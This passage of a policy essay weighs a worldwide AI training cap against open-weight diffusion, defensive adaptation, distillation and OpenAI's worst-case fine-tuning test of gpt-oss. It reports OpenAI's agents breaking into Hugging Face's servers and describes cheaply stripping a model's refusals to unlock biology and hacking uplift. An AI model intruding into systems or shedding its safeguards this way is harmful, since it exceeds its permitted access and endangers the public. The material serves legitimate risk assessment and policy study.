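Anthropic's internal models may count too, because they help with AI research. That help seems substantial if METR is right that the models account for most of a doubling in the pace of progress, although METR's interviewees described it as mostly assistance to human researchers. Anthropic had set a threshold of AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to 80,000 Hours, the company says in its latest filing for a stock market listing that it has now crossed that threshold.

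A cap would still have some value. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimates that AI companies devote roughly 10,000 times as much computing power to running their own models as ordinary users have. Inference on that scale happens in large data centres, where inspectors would already be present under the MIRI draft. Governments could monitor it there without interfering with anyone's desktop computer. Whether they would also have to monitor small users depends on what the public models can do.

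It is also hard to know how early a cap would have to begin. Barnett warns that it may be impossible to recognise the point of no return, and so recommends acting conservatively. Anthropic's public risk report in August put its speed-up at less than a factor of two. On 5 November METR published a review of that report's section on automated research, and KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A government that relied on the public report would have thought it had more time than it did.

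Barnett would have to give up unrestricted inference if tests showed that a model already in public hands met any part of his definition. Test results could also undercut the claim that a cap comes too late. If skilled teams repeatedly tried and failed to get mass-casualty help from the best open models, even with safeguards removed and fine-tuning allowed, a cap would still be in time for that kind of harm.

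## The view that defences matter more than limits on models

Both earlier camps think the amount of misuse depends mainly on which models exist and who holds them. A third group of writers thinks it depends more on the defences an attacker faces outside the model, such as an email filter or a laboratory supplier that checks its customers. Most of them oppose bans on open weights. Few discuss a worldwide training cap, so their view of one has to be inferred from their arguments against other restrictions.

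### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, set out this position in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking AI chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts most of their premises, agreeing that AI may make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects their conclusion that only strict nonproliferation can manage the danger.

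Toner's reason is that training the best model of the day gets more expensive over time, while matching any given level of ability gets cheaper. An ability that requires a world-class computing cluster often requires only a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments can therefore aim policy at the frontier, where few developers can afford to work, but if they want to keep one fixed ability out of everyone's hands, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, they have to watch more people every year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land fell under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

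She would rather use the delay between a frontier model showing an ability and that ability becoming widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". During it, defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare, for instance by helping power companies rework their security or by stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had proposed something similar in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, defining adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent.

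Toner would lengthen the buffer by keeping new frontier models private for a while and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, using trials that measure how much models help people make bioweapons. She therefore favours some restriction but objects to making it permanent.

The buffer may be short. In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and found that the gap had shortened. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. If the same lag applies to biology, that buffer ended during 2026 at the latest. She admits that her strategy could fail, for example if someone found a technique that suddenly made already public models much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no buffer.

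Toner also says that her argument doesn't apply to policies aimed at the frontier or at AI takeover, and a training cap is aimed at both. Her essay gives little reason to oppose a cap, though it gives reason to doubt one that politicians present as protection from terrorists. Scher and colleagues share her worry about falling costs. They warn that if methods keep improving, consumer computers will eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. Toner proposes adapting to this problem, while Scher and colleagues rely on the draft's limits on research.

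### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society at roughly the pace of earlier technologies, and they doubt that anyone can build a model that resists misuse. In their example of phishing, an attacker gathers personal details from social media, asks a model for a persuasive email and later uses the stolen passwords. The model's input doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or theft, because that information exists only in the attacker's code. Defences such as email scanning and browser warnings work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

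They also argue that restricting AI development "could backfire", because defenders need powerful systems too. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools it uses to find flaws in open-source software. They worry that if policies confine AI to a few companies, thousands of applications could depend on one model and a flaw in it would affect them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Windows.

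*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimates that nonproliferation can gain at most a few months. It points out that, for years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to their own systems. But the paper concedes that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk this time.

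The Breakthrough Institute, which has long criticised environmental alarm about technology, made a similar case in Breakthrough Journal in 2026. The two writers claim no expertise in AI and draw on their work on climate change and nuclear power. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones, and the useful interventions are closer at hand and less sweeping than either side expects. They accept that people could do terrible damage with AI, and complain that the safety debate neglects this in favour of the risk that AI will turn on its makers. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't settle whether familiar interventions would be enough.

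### The July 2026 letter

The companies that oppose restrictions on open weights also make the defensive argument. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared their letter to Washington on 24 July 2026, when it had 25 corporate signatories, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. The list grew to 77 firms, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and had passed 270 by 3 August, according to the copy on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

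The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also say that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see. Many of the signatories profit from open weights by selling chips or hosting. The list also includes the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which know defence well but also make money from selling it.

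One incident that month supports them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their guardrails wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. It turned to open-weight models, CBS News reports. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the same case but wrongly names Claude as the attacker. The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model without someone else's filters, which is a good reason to leave existing open models available but a much weaker reason to train new ones. A closed developer could also have met the need by giving trusted investigators an account with fewer filters.

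Cato's essay argues that government restriction is the greater danger because it would harm innovation and liberty. It cites a January 2026 study that put open models at more than 90% of closed models' capabilities. The narrow gap benefits small businesses that want a cheap model, but it also suggests there is little time to prepare defences before open models catch up with closed ones.

In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei agreed with much of the letter but disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely".

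### Marginal risk

These writers mostly want to judge a model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. This added harm can be large. Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for estimating it for open models. The estimate is the harm people would do if they had the new model as well as existing tools, minus the harm they would do with existing tools alone against existing defences.

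Uplift describes how much further one person gets with a model's help. Marginal risk also depends on how many people try and how many of them the defences stop. Suppose a model lets a criminal send ten times as many fraudulent emails. Victims receive ten times as many if filters catch none, but only a tenth of the original volume if filters catch 99%, plus any that get past the filters because they are better written. Better filters therefore reduce the model's marginal risk without any change to the model, which is why the measure suits people who want to spend money on defences.

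Narayanan and Kapoor write that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is widely available online. This tacitly assumes that models give bioterrorists little extra help, which a study of marginal risk has to test.

Kapoor and Bommasani found in 2024 that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still called it unclear how much risk open-weight models would add compared with closed ones. Kapoor and Bommasani's framework is therefore not proof that the added risk is low.

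Assessments of marginal risk do not always favour release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) weighs openness against its marginal risks and counts society's resilience among the four things that determine likely harm. It was written by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models. It concludes that developers should set more conservative test thresholds for triggering precautions when they release models openly.

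The baseline also rises with each release, an objection Özcan and colleagues made to OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. If each of ten successive releases adds 5% to the expected harm, each one looks tolerable, but together they raise it by 63%. A freeze would prevent most of this increase.

### When attack outruns defence

Scher and colleagues call resilience a noble aim but insufficient here. They think AI will probably enable some attacks that are cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against, possibly including attacks with biological weapons. In other fields, defenders may eventually win, but too late. For example, engineers might one day secure all critical computer systems, but AI could learn to attack them first. Superintelligence might also bring new kinds of weapons, and Scher and colleagues think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one technology will be both catastrophic and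 too hard to defend against.

That conclusion is easier to accept than it sounds, because it requires only one bad case among many technologies. But no particular case is argued for in detail, and several of the examples depend on a superintelligence.

Amodei worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the development and production of Covid-19 vaccines. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each of these steps now. The two sides disagree largely about how hard the materials are to get and whether a model can replace the skill. If an attacker has to buy something unusual, controls on its sale could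 work much faster than Amodei's comparison suggests, because they don't require a vaccine.

Attackers also adopt new tools faster than defenders. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by forecasters who expect very rapid progress, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. It cites a finding that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. Such individual adoption helps defence less, because a single doctor can consult a chatbot but cannot replace the hospital's network. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that attackers can skip slow organisational change.

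### What a freeze does to the buffer

A freeze on frontier development that binds every country and holds would stop the threat from growing, but it would also keep defenders from getting better models that would speed up their work. Which effect matters more depends on whether attackers already have the ability in question and on how much of the defensive work AI can do.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose hospitals, using today's models, need 36 months to protect themselves against one new kind of attack. Suppose also that, without a freeze, an ability found only in closed models reaches open ones after six months. The table shows how long the hospitals stay exposed.

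| Who has the ability when the freeze starts | Time that better models would save | Exposure without a freeze | Exposure under a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Half | 18 months | 36 months |
| Everyone | One sixth | 30 months | 36 months |
| Closed developers only, and the weights stay private | Half | 12 months | None |
| Closed developers only, and the weights leak after a year | Half | 12 months | 24 months |
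| Closed developers only, and the weights leak after a year | One sixth | 24 months | 24 months |

When an ability is already public, the freeze only hurts defenders on this count, and it hurts them a lot if AI does much of their work. The freeze helps with an ability still in private hands if the weights stay private long enough, which means at least two years in the "half" case.

The table follows a single ability, which makes the world without a freeze look safer than it would be. If a new dangerous ability appeared every year and hospitals were exposed to each one for 12 months, they would never be safe. Under the freeze, even in the worst row, exposure ends after three years, provided nobody finds a way to get much more out of the old models. Continued progress does better if one kind of defence handles each new attack as it comes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this from automated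 searches for software flaws, but it is less plausible for new pathogens.

Their account of slow adoption also weakens their warning about backfiring. If organisations take years to put a new tool to use, an understaffed hospital that hasn't yet installed this year's model loses little if next year's isn't released. Some defensive AI could also continue under a cap. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends models trained on normal activity and attack patterns, which can flag phishing or malicious DNA designs. Specialised systems like these would probably qualify for the MIRI draft's exemptions.

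Defenders can also use a stronger model against attackers who have a weaker one. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases. A freeze that binds everyone would preserve that lead, and companies could share their best closed models with hospitals and power companies for as long as the defensive work took. A freeze on the American frontier companies alone would gradually shrink that lead. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, which otherwise rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, warns against slowing defence while adversaries speed up their offence. This is a serious objection to a one-sided pause but a much weaker one to the MIRI draft.

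For attacks with no feasible defence, extra time to build one does little good. A freeze then helps only if it begins before the ability to carry out such attacks becomes public.

Someone also has to use the time a halt provides to build defences. Scher and colleagues suggest strong controls on misuse as one condition for lifting their restrictions, so they too expect governments to work on defences during the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming, even on measures that both sides support. They fear that a country relying on nonproliferation would neglect its defences and suffer more when a technical breakthrough made dangerous models cheap. The same could happen under a training cap if voters took it as a sign that the danger had passed.

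## Whether open-weight models would keep improving under a cap

Open-weight models could keep improving under a training cap. Their developers could find ways to train more capable models within the cap, and they could copy the closed models that stay in service. The longer they take to match today's closed models, the longer the cap protects against misuse that currently requires one.

### How an ability spreads

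Training a program to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to explain why AI capabilities spread beyond the companies that first reach them. The arithmetic AI chips do per dollar has doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for the ImageNet result every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Language models seem to be getting cheaper to train too. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

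Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given sum of money buys higher performance, so the largest spender also moves ahead. Tucker and colleagues (2020) had already made this distinction for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. Suppose only the largest laboratory can train a model with some new ability. A few years later a mid-sized company can do it, and eventually an individual can, but by then the laboratory has moved on to something harder.

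The leader loses this advantage when performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra spending has barely improved them since, and small developers have caught up. A training cap would also constrain the largest spenders, but it would limit the computation in a training run, not the resulting model's ability. At the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, money would hardly matter, because about 130 H100s, which cost roughly $4 million at 2025 prices, could finish such a run in three months. The performance effect would continue for everyone at the limit, because each better method would improve the best legal model.

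OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, new methods now reach other companies mainly when employees change jobs or when a rival makes the same discovery. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thinks the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A frontier company finds something new, such as training models to reason at length, and pulls ahead until the others work out what it did and copy it.

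Distillation speeds up the copying. A strong model's answers give a weaker one worked examples that the strong model's developer had to discover by expensive trial and error. This matters to developers who can't match the frontier companies' spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two of its Chinese rivals, Minimax and Zhipu, combined. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* credits distillation mainly with shortening the last, costly stretch between a strong model and a nearly frontier one. It grants that Chinese laboratories also have excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong base models of their own.

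A training cap would not prevent the theft of a closed model's weights, which give a thief the model's full abilities without a training run. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, along with saved intermediate versions, and that a determined attacker might extract weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware. A freeze would also make theft more rewarding, because a stolen frontier model could remain among the best in the world for years, whereas today it loses most of its edge within months.

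### The present lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

To measure the lag, Epoch took the best open model available on each day and found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because it counts one as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. The average gap in score was eight points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and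 GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Epoch gives two reasons why four months may be too low an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed companies also leave some of their best models unreleased, and a model without enough public results has no score.

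Other measures give a similar range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was by then another nine points ahead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. The lag has varied a good deal over time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, but only four months to respond to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, with DeepSeek-R1.

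The lag can also shrink suddenly. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on key benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks don't test hacking, so the release doesn't show that Amodei was wrong, but the four-month lag is clearly only an average.

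### What a lag can predict once the frontier stops

The lag between open and frontier models is measured while the frontier is advancing, but it is still a fair guide if only the frontier companies stop and everyone else continues as before. Open models would then reach roughly the frozen level within about half a year, or somewhat later if the frontier companies had stronger unreleased models, and then pass it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think that under an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement, the next-closest developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

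The lag is a much worse guide under a worldwide cap, because open developers have kept up with training runs that the cap would forbid. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8×10^24 FLOP and that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with 9.7×10^24, about six and ten times the MIRI limit. For a while after the cap took effect, the best open models would probably be the ones people had already downloaded, and new ones would overtake them only when better methods made up for the lost computation.

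But frontier companies would no longer be pulling away, so open-weight models would eventually reach the frozen level even if they improved slowly. They might improve faster than that. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took 3.3×10^24 FLOP and scores 133 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took an estimated 4.2×10^24 and scores 146. Over the same twelve months, the closed frontier moved from 143 (OpenAI's o1) to 154 (GPT-5.2). DeepSeek therefore gained slightly more than the frontier did, with about 27% more computation. This shows that a cap on FLOP alone would only weakly limit progress, though progress under a freeze could be slower than it was that year, when DeepSeek had o1's success to learn from and no limits on its research.

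### How long better methods would take

A simple formula gives the delay. Suppose a closed model took C FLOP to train, the cap is K, and better methods divide the computation required for any given ability by E each year. After t years, a model of the same ability takes C/E^t. It becomes legal to train when that number has fallen to K, which happens after

t = ln(C/K) / ln(E)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a closed model that xAI released in July 2025, is 5×10^26 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^24, developers would have to make training 500 times more efficient to match it. That takes 5.7 years if efficiency triples annually, 3.5 years if it improves sixfold and 1.5 years if it improves sixtyfold. The table adds two other models for which Epoch has an estimate.

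| Model to match | Score on Epoch's index | Training FLOP (estimated) | Wait at E = 3 | Wait at E = 6 | Wait at E = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | 147 | 5×10^26 | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 150 | 6.6×10^25 | 3.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.0 year |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 148 | 5.8×10^24 | 1.6 years | 1.0 year | 5 months |

The top and bottom rows give very different results for practically the same level of ability. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's score about six and a half months later with one eighty-sixth of the computation. Taken literally, this implies a 3,000-fold improvement in efficiency per year, which is not believable. Epoch labels its Grok 4 figure "speculative", and the true number may be much lower. xAI may also have gained little from the last few hundred million dollars it spent. Sixteen days after Grok 4's release, an open Alibaba model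 came within two points of its score, again with about 1% of the computation, so that ability evidently never required a run of 5×10^26 FLOP.

The sensible value of C is therefore the smallest amount of computation anyone has used to reach a given level, which makes the wait for Grok 4's level between five months and a year and a half. The bottom row also shows how long developers would have to wait under a cap before they could train replacements for the open models of early 2026.

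Nobody outside the companies can do the same calculation for the strongest closed models. Epoch has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The missing estimates matter much less than the choice of E, which changes the top row by four years. The formula uses the logarithm of C, so if a model took twice as much computation as people think, the wait at E = 3 would grow by less than eight months.

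### Why estimates of efficiency differ

The 3 in Barnett's range of 3 to 60 goes back to a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied how well language models predicted text over roughly a decade. Epoch later estimated about 6. Aaron Scher of MIRI arrived at 60 in December 2025 by looking at how much less computation later models needed to match earlier models' test scores.

Much of the difference comes from what each of them measured. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, which depends mostly on pre-training. Since about 2024, developers have made models much better at mathematics and programming through post-training, which does little for text prediction, so this measure would largely miss those gains. Test scores reflect them, along with gains from cleaner data and distillation. But scores also rise when developers tune models to the tests, which isn't real progress.

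Matching an earlier model is also easier than being first. The imitator knows the level is reachable, often knows roughly how to reach it, and may be able to train on the earlier model's answers. Open developers under a freeze would be in this position, so a rate well above 3 looks more appropriate for them than for a company at the frontier. But the highest rates come from a period when there was always a newer model to imitate and anyone could publish a better method, and a freeze could end both conditions.

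The formula also assumes that E stays constant, which would be surprising under a cap, even with no limits on research. Developers need experiments to find better methods, and those with less computing power find experiments harder to run, as Epoch AI notes of the Chinese companies. Under a cap, nobody could check whether a promising idea still worked in a very large run. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would take 1.8 years off every figure in the E = 3 column, eliminating the wait in the bottom row.

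The formula also leaves out data. A developer may know an efficient method but lack the data to use it. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2022 forecast that companies could run out of high-quality text by 2026 if they kept enlarging their training runs. A cap would ease that shortage, because smaller runs need less text. The scarce data would be what closed companies hold privately, such as records of millions of conversations with customers, and lack of access to it could keep open models behind for longer than the table suggests.

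Chip prices don't affect the wait, because the cap limits operations rather than spending, but they determine how many people can afford to train at the limit. If prices kept halving every two years, a cluster equal to sixteen H100s would fall from $500,000 to about $60,000 in six years, and inspectors would have many more owners to monitor. The estimate also omits post-training of models that are already public, which needs no large training run.

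### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they propose it because the same calculation that shows open models catching up to the frozen level also shows that they would surpass it.

Threefold annual progress also undermines the inspections. A private owner may keep up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and these would do the work of 48 after one year and of nearly 12,000 after six. With today's methods, about 12,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in three months. The director of the new international body could respond by lowering the cap immediately for thirty days, and for longer with American and Chinese approval. But to keep pace with threefold progress, the cap would have to fall to 10^23 FLOP after about two years, and sixteen unmonitored H100s can do that much computation in 73 days.

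Under the draft, nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. An unfamiliar method in the code of a monitored training run would be evidence that someone had done such research anyway. Verification would rely mainly on tracking people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they worked, and auditors would be placed inside organisations whose projects resembled prohibited research.

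A ban on research into better methods could be workable because few people are critical to it. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and think a few hundred are critical. The leading open developers are no harder to find than the closed ones. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 contributors and the Kimi K2 paper lists 168. A ban that China enforced would probably stop those teams from openly improving their methods. The drafters also expect most researchers to prefer a legal job, and cite a centre that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work from 1994.

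Encryption is one of their less encouraging precedents. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption software as a munition and controlled its export, but strong encryption spread abroad anyway. Knowledge of AI methods is more like encryption than plutonium because it fits in a paper or a person's memory, and Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the drafters estimate that millions have basic technical knowledge. They concede that developing a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

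Existing models might also weaken the ban. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. The draft's inspectors would not usually notice someone using an existing model for research, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the best closed models already help with it a good deal.

Even an imperfect ban could do a lot to prevent misuse. If it cut the yearly improvement from sixfold to 1.5-fold, the wait for a legal equivalent of GPT-5 would grow from 2.3 years to about ten, and the wait for a new Kimi K2.5 from one year to more than four. The ban would have to stop nearly all improvement to keep the frozen level out of reach for decades, as the drafters intend. A much less effective ban could be enough for hospitals and power companies that need a few years to improve their defences.

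### Distillation from the models that remain

A freeze would end the supply of new frontier models to distil from, but the existing closed ones would stay in service. The draft's articles on training and research do not mention distillation by name. The draft permits inference, which includes collecting a closed model's answers, and the usual limits would apply to training on those answers.

The draft's definition of frontier methods includes the generation of training data, so the international body could leave distillation off its approved list for monitored runs. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not be checked at all. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so a run of that size could train a model that uses 100 billion weights on about 17 million answers of a thousand tokens each. That is a lot of training data from a stronger model, and sixteen private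 chips could finish the run in a week.

The main obstacle to distillation would be the closed companies, which can look for customers who send suspiciously large numbers of systematic questions and ban them. Sequoia Capital expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation harder, slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, but not to end it where a state is behind it. A freeze would give the closed companies years to improve their detection without having to release a new model every few months. It would also give imitators years to collect answers from a model that wasn't getting any better, and they would keep the answers they had already saved even if their accounts were banned.

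Distillation trains a model on a closed model's outputs, so if the closed model refuses to discuss weapons, the student can't learn those answers from it directly, though it may still learn a good deal of ordinary biology and programming. The student also rarely ends up much better than its teacher at what it was taught, so under a cap, distillation would tend to stall near the level at which closed models were frozen.

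If closed companies can't stop imitators from training on their models' answers, the short waits in the table are more realistic, and open models might match the best closed models that were public at the freeze within a year or two. If they can, and the limits on research mostly hold, the gap could last well beyond that. Adding two rules to MIRI's text could make a longer gap more likely. One would ban training on a closed model's outputs without its developer's consent, and the other would ban publishing the weights of any model trained that way. Neither would catch someone working in secret on sixteen chips, but the leading open developers would have much more to lose by breaking the rules because they need customers and a public reputation.

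## What further training and better use can add to released models

Someone who has downloaded a model can make it more capable without waiting for the next one, by training their copy further, connecting it to other software or letting it work on a problem for longer. Most of this takes far too little computation for a training cap to restrict.

Removing a model's refusals gives users abilities the model already had when its developer published it, whereas adding ability lets it do things the published version couldn't do for anyone. Only added ability can therefore raise the ceiling that people expect a freeze on frontier development to put on misuse.

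### Removing refusals

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a copy to comply with unsafe requests (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The copy refused almost none of them, and the training could achieve this without lowering its scores on ordinary tests such as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

How much ability further training unlocks depends on the subject. On a set of long-form questions about making biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it beat the score of about 20% that OpenAI uses as a baseline for human experts. Some of the gain came from training in biology, but the model must have had much of the knowledge already. On the hacking tests, the published model never refused, so there were no refusals to remove. A model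 can score zero because it lacks an ability or because it refuses to answer, and a tester has to remove the refusals to find out which.

Removing a model's refusals costs at most a few thousand dollars, by Casper's estimate. Tse and colleagues report that even fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

They expect the risk at the frontier to be limited mainly to well-resourced actors, because the largest open models take a lot of computing power and skill to fine-tune and run. That seems right about the first person to modify a model. But one modified version can reach many users, as they point out, and those users need only enough hardware to run it. For a trillion-weight model, that means about sixteen H100s, which would stop most teenagers but probably not an organised gang that can rent the chips by the hour.

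### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a process they called malicious fine-tuning. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

The researchers assumed an attacker who was skilled, had specialist data and good training software, and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To estimate what the most sophisticated attacker of this kind could do, they used OpenAI's most effective training techniques. They did not publish the resulting weights.

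They compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to simulate an attacker who had bypassed them. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could do without it. They also included three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without fine-tuning them.

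| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
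| Professional-level hacking exercises | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated attacks on small networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 on these tests and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. On OpenAI's own tests, it scored somewhat below o3 overall.

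Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training gpt-oss to use a web browser, but neither helped with hacking. The model had a browser for the hacking exercises too, but didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4% of cases. Its score on the professional exercises rose by less than the margin of error. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for general work with tools, so training it on hacking exercises added little.

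The team also tried spending more computation on each problem. In biology, taking the most popular of many answers didn't help. In hacking, none of the extra techniques added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but someone trying to break into a live system would probably get caught first.

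Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss mainly with models people could already download, because a developer can do very little about misuse after release. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available but would not significantly advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The other open models in that comparison didn't get the same fine-tuning, so the study underestimates what a determined attacker could already have done with them. This strengthens the argument that gpt-oss added little, but it also means the danger from existing models was greater than the scores suggest. Wallace and colleagues caution that developers should also consider absolute risk, for the reason Özcan and colleagues gave, that small increases in risk add up.

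OpenAI's researchers say they may have fallen short of the model's full potential because their training data were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a reassuring result, but its researchers published the scores on which the modified model did better than competing open models, and brought in an outside group to run part of the testing.

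The finding that fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below o3 is reassuring only about one model from August 2025. By then, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product newer than o3, as High capability in biology. The best open models have improved a great deal since, so the finding is weak evidence of what fine-tuning could do to them. It probably still holds that when a developer has already trained a model hard for general skill, more training on a narrow subject may add little, while removing refusals and connecting the model to outside information can add a lot. A model released with less training would have more room to improve.

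### Better tools and longer reasoning

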